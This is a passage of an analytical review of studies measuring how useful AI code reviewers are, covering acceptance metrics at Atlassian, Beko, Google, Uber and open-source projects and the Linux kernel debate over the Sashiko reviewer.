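| Pull requests | 43,633 | 42,981 |
| Median time from opening to completion | 14.35 hours | 20.73 hours |
| Average number of human comments | 2.87 | 4.45 |

At Atlassian, pull requests with automated comments took 31% less time at the median and received 35.6% fewer human comments than those without. But whether a pull request got an automated comment depended on what the automated reviewer found and what its filters let through, and both depend on the code, so this was not a randomized comparison. If the reviewer tended not to comment on changes that raised hard design questions, those changes would have taken longer and drawn more human discussion anyway.

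The team recognised this problem and also examined weekly figures from a year before the general rollout to 24 weeks after it. Completion times and the number of human comments both fell significantly. These figures are better evidence because they don't depend on which pull requests the reviewer commented on. However, the statistical model, as Tantithamthavorn and colleagues describe it, used a single variable to separate the period before the rollout from the period after it, so a decline that had already begun, or another new tool introduced around the same time, could produce the same result.

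The fall in human comments is also hard to interpret, because two possible causes would look the same in Atlassian's records. People may have written less because the machine had already made their points, which would save work without losing anything, or because they read the code less carefully once the machine had reviewed it.

Engineers rarely clicked the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so the team also collected written feedback. One engineer said the reviewer had caught a typo that could have broken a feature. Others complained that it didn't understand the surrounding code. In one case, it had apparently mistaken JavaScript code for PHP code.

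### Slower reviews at Beko

Beko introduced an automated reviewer, which ran on a version of GPT-4, on a first project in November 2023 and had extended it to ten projects by June 2024. Cihan and colleagues studied the three projects that had used it longest. They analysed 4,335 pull requests, 1,568 of which came after the reviewer was introduced.

The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Projects differed greatly, and each difference was statistically significant.

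| Beko | Average closing time before | Average closing time after | Human comments per pull request, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 and 0.29 |
| Project 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 and 0.08 |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 and 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 and 0.28 |

Some of the extra time may have gone into worthwhile fixes, but developers also had much more to read. Human reviewers at Beko had left about one comment for every three pull requests, while the automated reviewer averaged 3.65 comments on each. From May 2024, developers also had to record how they had handled each comment before they could close a pull request. At Atlassian, people already wrote several comments per pull request, so the two that the automated reviewer added were a much smaller increase.

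Like Atlassian's study, this was not a controlled experiment. Much of the data came from the summer, when more of Beko's developers were on holiday, and review time rose in some of the three projects and fell in others. The study shows that adding an automated reviewer doesn't reliably speed up review, but it can't establish that the tool caused the delay.

Cihan and colleagues also surveyed 22 developers, and 14 of them thought the reviewer had slightly improved code quality. Ten thought it had sped up development, even though pull requests were taking longer on average, and three thought it had slowed development down. Some complained about suggestions outside the scope of the task. One said that each fix set off a new review, and that the later rounds were often redundant. Another worried that human reviewers would assume the bot had already reported any problem worth raising.

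Google ran the most rigorous test of whether automated comments save time, although it used the older AutoCommenter. In July 2023 the company switched the tool on for a randomly chosen half of its developers. Vijayvergiya and colleagues found a slight improvement in coding speed, but no statistically significant change in how long reviews took, how much time developers actively spent on them, or how many rounds they took. AutoCommenter only checked coding guidelines, so a modern automated reviewer might have a larger effect. But random assignment rules out the kind of explanation that could account for the results at Atlassian and Beko.

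### What "resolved" means

Beko's 73.8% is one of the highest figures in the table, and it is based on developers' own reports of what they did. "Resolved" meant that the developer had implemented the suggestion. "Won't fix", which developers chose for 21.3% of comments, meant that the comment was faulty or that they couldn't implement it. "Closed" covered suggestions that weren't implemented for any other reason.

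Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that a busy developer could pick "Resolved" just to clear a comment, and their other data give some reason to suspect this. Developers labelled about 1,040 comments "Resolved", but the team counted only 88 commits made after the automated reviewer's comments and before any human comment, plus 69 made after a human comment. If these counts cover the same pull requests, each commit would have had to address between six and seven comments on average. One commit can fix several problems, but the automated reviewer posted fewer than four comments on a typical pull request.

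Developers on Project 3 labelled 90% of comments "Resolved", the highest share of any project, but gave the reviews an average rating of 3 out of 5. Developers on Project 1 labelled 55% "Resolved" and gave an average rating of 4.04. The ratings cover only 38 pull requests, so the difference could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that the label tracks quality.

On GitHub, a comment is resolved when a developer closes its discussion. In August 2026, GitHub began letting developers give "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" as the reason for closing a Copilot comment. Without that reason, a closed discussion could mean that the developer fixed the code or that the comment was wrong.

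ByteDance measures acceptance from changes to the code instead of developers' reports. Its Outdated Rate is the share of comments seen by developers in a given week for which at least one flagged line changed in a later commit. This is easy to compute for every comment, but a line may change for an unrelated reason, and a developer may fix the problem elsewhere without changing the flagged line. Sun and colleagues accept that the rate doesn't prove developers were responding to the comment. For the first ten weeks of their records, the rate stayed at about 15% even as the share of correct comments rose.

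Uber's check comes closer to testing whether the problem is gone. Uber runs uReview five more times on the final diff and counts the original comment as addressed if none of those runs produces a similar one, with an adjustment for deleted code. It uses five runs because a language model's output varies, and a single run might miss a problem that is still there.

How well this works depends on how consistently uReview reports the problem. If each review of the same code independently reports the problem with probability q, the chance that all five miss it is (1 − q)⁵.

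| Chance that one review reports the problem (illustrative) | Chance that five reviews all miss it, with the code unchanged |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 59% |

Five reviews are plenty to detect a problem that uReview usually reports, but they can easily miss one that it reports only occasionally, and some false positives are probably of this kind. If uReview had a one-in-ten chance of reporting a particular false problem, the five later reviews would probably not repeat it. Uber would then count the comment as addressed, even though it was wrong and the developer had ignored it. Uber's filters may remove most such comments, but the 65% could still include some.

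Even a change made in response to a comment doesn't show that the comment was right. An Atlassian engineer called one incorrect comment a good suggestion because it drew attention to something worth explaining in the code. If the engineer added that explanation on the flagged lines, the incorrect comment could count towards Atlassian's 38.7%.

### From a changed line to a repaired defect

A correct comment can also lead to a change that doesn't remove the defect. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function, parse_quantity, that should reject any quantity that isn't positive. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and four revisions follow.

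| Revision | What the developer does | Have the flagged lines changed since the comment? | Does the code reject −3? | Is the defect gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reformats the code | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Moves the check to a helper function that also rejects zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Changes the helper so that it accepts zero again | Yes | Yes | No |

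A firm that checks for changed lines would count the comment as accepted after the first revision, even though the function still behaves exactly as before. Testing the reviewer's example would avoid that mistake, but the test would pass from the second revision onwards while the code still accepted zero. In the fourth revision, a change to another function brings the defect back, so someone watching only the flagged lines would miss it.

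Alenezi built synthetic revision histories for 441 such concerns, using small Python programs with 12 kinds of defect. Hidden tests showed whether each defect was present after each revision. Alenezi then tried a simple rule that marked a concern as resolved as soon as the flagged lines changed and never checked it again. The rule marked the concern as resolved in 460 (72.9%) of the 631 assessed cases where the defect was still present. In another 41 cases, it left the concern open although the developer had fixed the defect by adding code around the flagged line.

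The 72.9% error rate shows how the error can arise, but doesn't estimate how often it occurs in real projects. Alenezi wrote the scripts that determined how many histories contained a purely cosmetic edit, a partial fix or a relapse. Cosmetic edits account for 194 of the 631 cases, and the rule gets all of them wrong, so the error rate would have been lower with fewer of them. Alenezi also stresses that the rule doesn't reproduce the method of GitHub or any other company.

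In Google's study of AutoCommenter on real code, an automated comparison of 6,000 pairs of code versions found that 50% of comments no longer applied to the same lines when the developer merged the change. Vijayvergiya and colleagues inspected 40 of these cases by hand and found that the developer had directly fixed the problem in 80% of them, so they estimated that developers fixed the problems raised in 40% of all comments. About one in five apparent fixes was therefore not a real one. By comparison, 47% of the "resolved" verdicts in Alenezi's histories were wrong. Google's sample is small, though, and a comment about a coding guideline is probably easier to satisfy fully than one about faulty logic.

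Better evidence of repair is possible, but it requires writing tests for each comment. When Alenezi used three tests per concern and repeated them whenever relevant code changed, the share of remaining defects wrongly called resolved fell to 11%. The share was 37% when the only test was the reviewer's original example, repeated in the same way. With three tests but no repeats after the first success, it was 30%, because the defect sometimes came back. Most of the firms in the table stop checking by the time the developer merges the change, so their figures would miss defects that return later.

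### Which comment deserves the credit

Firms such as ByteDance also use records of developers' responses to decide which review rules to keep. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka et al., 2026) examines how well such records show what a rule contributes. It studies Kleene, an automated reviewer that developers at the Japanese company GA technologies run on their own code before they open a pull request. A language model turns useful points from past discussions between human reviewers and code authors into general instructions, which become Kleene's rules. Kleene's later comments cite the rule they rely on.

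Over 65 days, 464 rules had at least one opportunity to be useful. Kleene named 259 of them in at least one comment it drafted, and 195 in at least one comment it didn't withhold. For 94 rules, or 20% of the 464, at least one comment had a recorded code change. The largest drop was the 205 rules that Kleene never named. Asada and colleagues couldn't tell whether those rules were irrelevant to the code or Kleene had failed to look them up.

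The acceptance rate for individual comments depends heavily on whether withheld comments are included. Kleene drafted 1,799 comments that named a known rule, withheld about half, and recorded a code change for 190, which is 11% of the comments it drafted or 21% of those it didn't withhold. The count of 190 is itself uncertain. In 58 cases, another part of Kleene had commented on the same line in the same session and also had a code change recorded, so a single fix may have counted twice. In addition, 51 of the 190 changes came from sessions outside the interactive mode, where developers make the decisions, and Kleene also has an automatic mode in which it makes repairs itself.

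Asada and colleagues read every comment that named any of 12 selected rules, including some comments that Kleene had withheld. Excluding the 24 comments they had used to choose the rules, there were 79, of which 45 asked for no change. In 27 of those 45, Kleene reported that the rule applied. One comment identified duplicated code but requested no change because the developer had already left a note about it and linked to a planned fix. Counting how often Kleene named the rule would not distinguish that comment from one demanding a repair.

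A successful comment also does not show that the human reviewers' original advice was what helped. The comments on these 12 rules relied on 56 passages in the rules. Only two stated something a human had explicitly said in the original discussion. Another 38 added conditions or steps to a human's point, and for the other 16 the researchers found no matching point. In one discussion, reviewers had only suggested setting a maximum length for a list. The resulting rule added a warning about resource use that grows with the number of items, and a later comment used that warning to criticise code that sent a separate notification for every record.

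The additions may be improvements. In a small experiment, Asada and colleagues gave a model 10 code changes that each contained a problem it should report. The model fully identified 3 of the problems with no guidance, 8 when given the original human discussion, and all 10 when given the extracted rule. The difference between 8 and 10 could easily be due to chance. A team that saw only which of the rule's comments were accepted could not tell that the unedited discussion might have worked almost as well.

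## Developers' replies to automated comments in open-source projects

Review discussions in open-source projects are public, so researchers can look in developers' replies for the reasons behind their actions, which a closed discussion or a changed line doesn't reveal. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* does this for CodeRabbit, which had more than 200,000 installations on GitHub by March 2026. The study covers 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers replied to, from 10,191 pull requests in 239 repositories, between the product's release in September 2023 and September 2025.

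The researchers read 297 of these comments, along with the code and the replies, and sorted the replies into three groups. GPT-5.1's labels largely agreed with theirs, and it then labelled the rest. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with a colleague and rejected 56.3%.

The two main categories, acceptance and rejection, are both broad. A developer who promised a fix in a later pull request counts as accepting the comment, and the researchers didn't check whether the fix arrived. They instructed GPT-5.1 to label a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed with the suggestion or tagged a colleague. A developer who only asked CodeRabbit for an explanation would count as rejecting the comment, so the 56.3% figure for rejections probably overstates outright refusals.

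### Reasons for rejection

| Reason | Share of the 17,500 rejections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 43.3% | CodeRabbit warned that a program would load pages of results forever, but the server tells it when to stop |
| Deliberate trade-off | 23.7% | It asked for error handling in a prototype that the developer wanted to keep simple |
| Personal preference | 18.3% | It offered to condense repetitive test code that the developer found readable |
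| Out of scope | 10.0% | It questioned the styling code in a change meant only to reorganise one component |
| Redundant | 4.7% | It raised a dependency problem that the project was already tracking |

The study classes false positives, redundant comments and out-of-scope comments as "invalid", and these account for 58% of rejections. But an out-of-scope comment can be correct. False positives alone make up 24% of all comments with replies, and that figure assumes developers are right about their own code. For example, the warning about endless loading is wrong only as long as the server reports the last page correctly.

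The researchers also looked at what caused the false positives. In 43.0% of them, CodeRabbit misunderstood the design or behavior of the wider system, and in another 10.3% it missed relevant code in other files. Access to more of the repository might prevent many of these errors. But in 43.4%, CodeRabbit misread the code it was commenting on. It once warned that a function used two names the file never imported, when the developer had already deleted the function.

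Developers raise similar objections to other products, in different proportions. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python repositories. They read 470 discussions that developers had left unresolved, but in 114 of these the developer had accepted the comment. In 112 of the other 356 (31%), developers defended a deliberate design decision, and in 67 (19%) they called the suggestion incorrect. Contributors with more experience in the project wrote 81 of the 112 defences, which suggests that many of these comments failed because the tools lacked information that isn't in the code.

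In both studies, many rejected comments weren't false, so precision could be much higher than 43.7% even with a rejection rate of 56.3%. The rejection rate is a better measure of how many comments developers wanted than of how many were correct.

### Comments about defects and about maintainability

About 76% of CodeRabbit's comments concerned how the program functions, such as missing features, faulty logic or unchecked input, and the other 24% concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. Human reviewers have tended to comment more on maintainability than on function. Only 14% of the comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted at Microsoft were about defects.

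Developers rejected the two kinds at almost the same rate, but for different reasons.

| CodeRabbit comments with replies | Functional | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected as invalid | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Rejected as contrary to the developer's choices | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| All rejections | 56.2% | 56.7% |

This may be because functional comments are harder to get right. Checking a claim that a program will crash may require knowledge of the whole system, and the claim can be false, whereas advice to reorganise a function is rarely false, though the developer may not want it. CodeRabbit was therefore less reliable on the comments that matter most for finding faults.

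The share of CodeRabbit's comments that developers accepted rose by about 0.5 percentage points a month, or roughly 12.5 points over the 25 months. Among rejected comments, the share rejected as invalid fell by about 7.5 points, while rejections due to deliberate trade-offs became more common. Better underlying models could explain this pattern, since they would make fewer technical mistakes but still lack information about a team's decisions. But the mix of projects using CodeRabbit probably changed too, and the kinds of comments that developers answered may also have changed.

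### Predicting rejection

The researchers also trained small models to predict from a comment, with or without the code change, whether the developer would reject it. They scored each model by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted rejections that were actual rejections, and recall is the share of actual rejections that the model predicted. F1 is high only if both are high. The best model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, had a precision of 68% and a recall of 87%, for an F1 of 76%. Large models without this training did worse. The best reached an F1 of 64%, and GPT-5.1 never exceeded 24%.

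The trained model's F1 of 76% is only slightly higher than the 72% that a rule would get by predicting rejection for every comment. Rejections are so common that this rule would have a precision of about 56%, with a recall of 100%. If the model were used as a filter on 100 comments, it would remove about 49 of the 56 that developers would reject, but it would also remove about 23 of the 44 that they would have accepted or discussed.

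### The comments nobody answered

CodeRabbit started 332,693 discussions in the 239 projects, and developers replied to only 9% of them. From the replies alone, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3%, if developers silently dismissed all the others, to 94%, if they silently accepted them all.

Replies could be more negative or more positive than developers' overall response. They may be more negative because a developer who agrees with a comment can simply fix the code, while one who disagrees may want to explain why, especially as CodeRabbit stores such feedback for use in later reviews. But developers may ignore comments they see as noise, so the comments that get replies may be the ones that seemed worth some thought. The choice of projects adds to the uncertainty, because the researchers kept only those where people had tagged CodeRabbit in more than 20 pull requests. These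 teams could be its keenest users or the ones that argued with it most.

Evidence from other products suggests that replies do lean towards disagreement. Cynthia and colleagues found that project members marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These rates are much higher than CodeRabbit's 36.4%, but members can also mark a discussion as resolved to dismiss a bad comment. Developers replied to only 7% of the comments that stayed unresolved.

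*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review discussions in 300 open-source projects and checked whether related code changes followed. An automated reviewer had started about 154,000 of these discussions on human-written code. Around 85% of the discussions that automated reviewers started ended without a reply. In 24.5% of all those started on human-written code, a related change followed without any reply, so roughly 60% had neither a reply nor a related change. When a person did reply, a related change followed directly in only 19.1% of cases.

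The CodeRabbit figures may therefore overstate how often developers actively disagreed, while leaving out many comments that had no effect. The true acceptance rate could be above or below 36.4%, depending on which of these two errors is larger.

### Human comments in the same projects

Two studies compare automated reviewers with people working on the same projects, and in both, developers acted on human comments far more often.

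Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined 16 reviewers that run through GitHub Actions, which starts a project's scripts automatically at set points, such as when someone opens a pull request. They found 22,326 machine comments in 178 repositories. To compare machine and human comments, they kept only English comments on merged pull requests, which left 4,486 by four tools and 1,166 by people, from the same 51 repositories and periods. Language models then judged whether later changes had addressed each comment. In a test on 150 comments, these judgements matched human labels about 91% of the time.

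Developers addressed 60% of the human comments. For the four tools, the figures were 0.9%, 4.2%, 6.5% and 19.2%.

Much of this gap comes from old, crude tools, which ran on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. The most widely used one sent each changed file to the model with a short request for a brief review, and 40% of its comments contained no specific suggestion. The tool that reached 19.2%, an early open-source reviewer from CodeRabbit, attached comments to particular lines and gave the model more than 400 words of instructions. Newer models also helped. Developers addressed 12.6% of the comments with a specific suggestion from GPT-4 models, compared with 5.4% of those from GPT-3.5 models.

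Zhong and colleagues studied newer automated reviewers and still found that developers adopted human suggestions far more often than machine suggestions. They looked at comments that included replacement code and counted a suggestion as adopted if the merged code had moved closer to it. Developers adopted 56.5% of 25,673 human suggestions and 16.6% of 88,011 machine suggestions. For suggestions about defects, the rates were 53.7% and 16.7%.

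Several features of this comparison favour the human reviewers. They wrote out replacement code in only 21% of the discussions they started, against 57% for machines, and probably did so mainly when they were sure of the fix. The human comments also go back to 2022, before most of the automated reviewers existed. A developer can also reject the proposed code but accept the criticism. The researchers read 383 machine suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. In 24.0% of cases the developer had fixed the problem in a different way, and in 28.7% the suggestion was incorrect.

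Automated reviewers compare better with people on the number of suggestions adopted than on the adoption rate. Developers adopted about 14,600 machine suggestions and about 14,500 human ones, but they didn't adopt some 73,000 other machine suggestions, compared with about 11,000 from people. For defects alone, they adopted roughly 5,500 machine suggestions and 330 human ones, although people often report a defect without writing the fix.

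A third study, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026), examined merge rates in AIDev, a public collection of pull requests written by coding agents. Among those that received comments but no formal verdict, developers merged 45.2% of the 281 that only bots had reviewed and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed.

The study attributes some of this difference to noisy bot comments, but its evidence is weak. It measured noise by searching for keywords such as those for crashes and security holes, so a useful comment that used different words could count as noise. It did this only for 98 pull requests that developers had closed without merging, so it can't show whether the comments on merged ones were better. GitHub's security scanner, which is a different kind of tool from a general reviewer, reviewed 36 of the 98. There is also a simpler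 explanation for the low merge rate. If no maintainer is interested in a change, no person will review it and it probably won't be merged.

### Why company figures are usually higher

Most acceptance rates that firms publish are well above CodeRabbit's 36.4%. Bias in who replies may explain some of the difference. Cursor compared six products on public pull requests using a measure that didn't depend on replies, and CodeRabbit scored 49%. Tuning for a particular company can't explain that gap of almost 13 points, because the product is the same. But Cursor may have looked at more recent reviews from different projects.

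In-house tuning probably explains part of the remaining gap. Uber and Atlassian could study their own developers' responses for months and remove the comments those developers disliked. Open-source projects mostly install a general product and adjust it lightly. In the GitHub Actions study, 83% of the 178 repositories changed at least one optional setting, but the most common change mainly set the language of the comments. Tuning may also be why Atlassian's developers acted on machine comments nearly as often as human ones, while the public studies show a wide difference between the two.

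Firms also choose what to publish. A company that abandons an automated reviewer has little reason to write a paper about it, so published company results probably come from the more successful projects. University researchers have less at stake, though they aren't always outsiders. Kla Tantithamthavorn, who wrote the CodeRabbit study with three others, was also first author on Atlassian's paper about its own reviewer.

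### When the author is also a machine

All these studies treat replies and code changes as evidence of what people think of a comment. This evidence is becoming less reliable, because an AI product may have written the pull request under review. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 public pull requests that AI products had both written and reviewed. In 208,145 of them, the same product did both. The number of these pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

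The dataset includes only machine reviews, so people may have reviewed some of these pull requests as well. AI-written text in people's comments is harder to detect. Zhong and colleagues identified people by their accounts, and they acknowledge that a comment from a human account may contain such text.

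## Automated review of Linux kernel patches

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, controls how programs share a computer's memory and hardware. Developers email patches to public mailing lists, where the maintainers responsible for each part of the kernel decide what to merge. Since March 2026, an automated reviewer called Sashiko has also commented on these patches. Its reviews are public, as are many of the arguments about them. In one of these arguments, experts drew opposite conclusions from the same reviews.

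Google engineer Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko on 17 March. It ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, Google paid for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owned the code (Gushchin, 2026, *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*). Writing on LWN, a news site about Linux development, Corbet (2026, *Development tools*) welcomed the system but worried that kernel developers would come to depend on Google and that, if the company stopped donating model time, they might by then have lost some of their ability to review code themselves.

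### How Sashiko reviews a patch

*Google unveils Sashiko AI review tool for Linux kernel* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the stages of a Sashiko review as of November 2026. Sashiko first gathers the code surrounding a patch, including the modified functions, the data structures involved and the functions that directly call the modified ones. In a planning stage, it then selects the specialist checks the patch needs and sets how much reasoning to use for each.

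Up to seven specialist sessions run in parallel, and each checks for one class of problem, such as locking errors or security holes. In this example, the locking session might flag that the new exit leaves the lock held, so any code waiting for the lock would wait forever. Another might raise the possibility that the function could receive an empty value and crash.

Each session produces a list of concerns and a list of possible problems it investigated and ruled out. A lead verifier checks both lists. It can confirm the locking bug from the function itself, so that bug goes into the report. Whether the empty value is a problem depends on code elsewhere, so a separate agent examines the places that call the function. If every caller checks the value first, the concern is dropped.

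Sashiko phrases its final report as questions, as a human maintainer might. Google also publishes the prompts, the reasoning and the ruled-out bugs, so a kernel developer who gets an empty review can look up which potential bugs Sashiko dropped and why.

Chris Mason, a kernel developer, wrote the first version of the prompt collection, which includes guides to different parts of the kernel. In a reply to the announcement, Mason (2026) said that the guides were mostly AI-generated and that reviewers would surely find inaccuracies in them, though they weren't wrong enough to be useless. An error in a guide could affect every review of that part of the kernel, and the verification stage might miss it if it relied on the same guide.

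### A test on bugs that people had missed

When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" tag naming the earlier change that caused it, which makes it possible to collect patches known to have contained a bug. Gushchin took an unfiltered set of 1,000 recent bugs with these tags and found that Sashiko could detect 53% of them. A couple of months earlier, the figure had been in the low 30s. The increase came from better models, better prompts and changes to the review stages.

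Gushchin pointed out that human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs in the test. The test included only bugs that people had missed, because a bug caught in review never reaches the main codebase or gets a "Fixes:" tag. Any human reviewer, however good, would have scored zero, so this doesn't show that Sashiko is better than people at review.

The comparison could be misleading. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that developers submit patches with 5,000 bugs and human reviewers catch 4,000 of them, or 80%, before merging. Sashiko then finds 530 of the remaining 1,000. Its overall rate could still be higher or lower than 80%, because nobody has tested it on the 4,000 bugs that people caught. Some of those might be easy for people and hard for a model, such as code that works but breaks an unwritten agreement between two maintainers.

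The test is much better evidence that Sashiko is useful alongside human reviewers. Sashiko found about half of the known bugs they had missed, and Gushchin argued that some of the others, such as tricky build failures and performance problems, were very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code. But finding a bug only helps if the patch's author recognises the comment as correct and acts on it, which the test didn't measure. The test also left out bugs that nobody has discovered yet.

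The test also did not count false positives. Gushchin had only checked some reviews by hand, and judged that Sashiko was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes raised too many minor points. He asked for a vetted set of bug-free patches, on which any reported bug would be a false positive.

In *False positive identification rate* (2026), a discussion among LWN readers, a commenter called iabervon argued that false positives could make code worse as well as waste time, for example if Sashiko caught half the bugs but its mistaken comments led developers to introduce twice as many. Another commenter, Paf, who uses Sashiko, thought the worry was overblown. Paf had not yet seen it firmly call something a bug and be wrong, and said that its less reliable comments were usually worded as doubts. The 53% figure doesn't measure how false positives affect the code, because the test ended when Sashiko reported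 a bug and no developer had to respond.

### Morton's proposal

The main dispute over Sashiko began two days after its announcement, in the part of the kernel that manages memory. Lorenzo Stoakes, who maintains some of this code, had posted *mm/huge_memory* (2026), a series of nine patches to tidy up an overcomplicated function. Andrew Morton, the lead maintainer, had already taken them into his tree, the copy of the code where he collects patches, when Sashiko raised possible problems about half a day later. The replies to the series turned into a long argument about how much authority an automated reviewer should have.

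Morton first suggested giving authors a day or so to read Sashiko's review before he took their patches. Two days later he said he would not apply a patch series "unless all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly refuted", and that he would also wait if Sashiko had failed to apply the patches to its own copy of the kernel.

Stoakes objected strongly. He had just worked a 13-hour day revising three patch series, and two of them failed to apply in Sashiko even though they applied to the memory-management code. He estimated that about half of Sashiko's comments were valid. The rest included points unrelated to the patch and a hallucination about how one of the kernel's warning macros works. Under Morton's rule, somebody would have to explain why each invalid comment was wrong, and Sashiko could keep producing them indefinitely.

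He also worried that a newcomer might rewrite a patch again and again to satisfy hallucinated objections until a human reviewer told them to stop, and that Sashiko might contradict a maintainer. Some of its reports were so complicated that only an expert could tell whether they mattered, which added work for the people who were already the most overloaded.

Morton (2026) wrote that a hit rate of 50% was "plenty high enough" to justify the time people spent checking Sashiko's output. Sashiko found bugs, and he considered not adding bugs the first rule of kernel development. He thought it was a good trade if the project merged less code with fewer bugs as a result.

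The cost-benefit rule for posting comments partly supports each side. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that an uncaught ordinary bug wastes 60 minutes and a false alarm wastes 10 minutes beyond the time spent checking it. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is then worth posting if checking it takes less than 25 minutes. Many kernel bugs waste far more than an hour, which supports Morton's position. But many of the disputed comments were about minor matters, and an expert may well need more than 25 minutes to check a claim about memory management.

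The maintainers also argued about human review. Pedro Falcato, another developer, found it almost insulting that the project might require a language model's approval when it did not require review by the human experts responsible for the code. Morton replied that very little unreviewed material got through. Mike Rapoport, another memory-management maintainer, then posted figures showing that between 9% and 14% of the changes in each of the last four releases had no recorded review. The share had been 40% in the release before those, and fell after the project made named people responsible for particular areas. Rapoport agreed that slowing down to reduce bugs could be worthwhile, but said the same argument supported waiting for human reviewers, who can also spot code that will be hard to maintain.

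Gushchin thought it unreasonable to make patch authors address every point Sashiko raised, partly because its output could change each time it ran, but reasonable to expect them to answer critical and high-severity concerns. He thought most people would want a system that found every bug and had a false positive rate of 20%. Stoakes replied that Sashiko was very far from that.

Their practical proposals were closer than the tone of the argument suggests. Stoakes was already using Sashiko to help review other people's patches. He wanted the maintainers of each area to decide which of Sashiko's critical and high-severity findings deserved attention, with no duty to answer the rest. He also suggested a tick or cross beside each comment, so that developers could record their verdicts without explaining them. David Hildenbrand, who according to Stoakes's figures had reviewed more of Morton's recent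 changes than anyone else, wanted Sashiko to report only serious problems, and only with extremely high confidence.

### Hit rates per review and per comment

Morton (2026) searched for his own emails that mentioned Sashiko and counted how the patches' authors had replied. In 22 cases the author said changes were needed, in two the author said they weren't, and one reply was unclear. A few more authors said their patch was fine but other code needed changing, and 10 to 15 hadn't replied. Morton called this "a really high hit rate".

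Stoakes answered that the count measured the share of reviews in which Sashiko was right about at least one thing, while his own estimate of about 50% referred to individual comments. A review with one correct comment and four false ones would count as a success. With 10 unanswered emails, the share of successful reviews was 22 out of 35, or about 63%.

Both men could have been right. If each comment is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a review with n comments has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing at least one correct comment.

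| Comments in the review | Chance of at least one correct comment, if 50% of comments are correct | The same, if 20% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 75% | 36% |
| 3 | 88% | 49% |
| 5 | 97% | 67% |

Among the 25 emails with a reply that fell into Morton's first three groups, the hit rate was 88%. If each review had three comments, the rate would be about 88% even if half of the comments were wrong. The hit rate per review also rises as a reviewer posts more comments, so a noisier reviewer can look more successful.

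A patch author deciding whether to open a review needs to know the share of reviews that contain something useful. The rate per comment is a better guide to the work involved if somebody has to answer every point, as Morton proposed. His figures may also somewhat overstate the reviews' usefulness, because he decides which patches to merge and the patch authors were replying to him. Some may have agreed to a doubtful change because it was easier than arguing.

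Developers elsewhere in the kernel gave similar estimates to Stoakes's but found the comments more useful. Brost (2026), writing about the graphics code in April, put Sashiko's "batting average" at about .500 and said that even its misses were generally helpful because they questioned assumptions. In *Everyone insane or what?* (2026), another discussion on LWN, the developer pbonzini reported that Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his patch series, including a few small bugs. He argued that human reviewers also raise false positives, which people call questions.

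A commenter called pm215 replied that answering a human's mistaken question at least teaches that person something, while a false positive from a machine is "pure loss". However, pbonzini found some mistaken warnings useful, such as one about a problem that couldn't currently occur but deserved a note in the code. This helps explain why people who agree that about half the comments are right can disagree about their value. An author about to send out a complicated patch can use a second opinion that is right half the time. A maintainer who handles many such patches receives far more mistaken comments and benefits less from each correct one.

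Gushchin himself said that many of the issues Sashiko raised were real but arguably not worth anyone's time, so the share of comments that were correct can overstate the share worth answering.

### Bugs the author did not write

Brian Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, suspected that something other than false positives was annoying maintainers. Sashiko reads the code around a patch, so it might be telling patch authors about old bugs they hadn't created, and it might be repeating those reports each time somebody changed nearby code. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (Exelbierd, 2026) tests both ideas on Sashiko's public records.

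Exelbierd collected 204 memory-management reviews containing 466 findings and sorted the findings with a program that searched for about 50 patterns of wording. For example, "this patch adds" suggested a finding about the patch, and "not introduced by this patch" suggested an older bug.

| Subject of the finding | Share of findings | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted patch | 72% | 74 words |
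| How the patch interacts with existing code | 12% | 103 words |
| Bugs that were there before | 9% | 62 words |
| Unclassified | 8% | 47 words |

The older bugs appeared in 19% of reviews, where they took up 28% of the text on average, or about 19 extra lines. In a few reviews they took up more than three quarters of the text. Most patch authors would therefore hardly notice the problem, but those who received one of these reviews were asked, in part, to deal with somebody else's bug. Under Morton's rule they would have had to respond before he merged their own work.

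Exelbierd found no support for the second idea when comparing findings within 16 parts of the kernel. Only one pair was similar enough to count as a repeat, and it came from two similar patches by the same author. The program compared wording, though, so it could have missed the same bug described in different terms.

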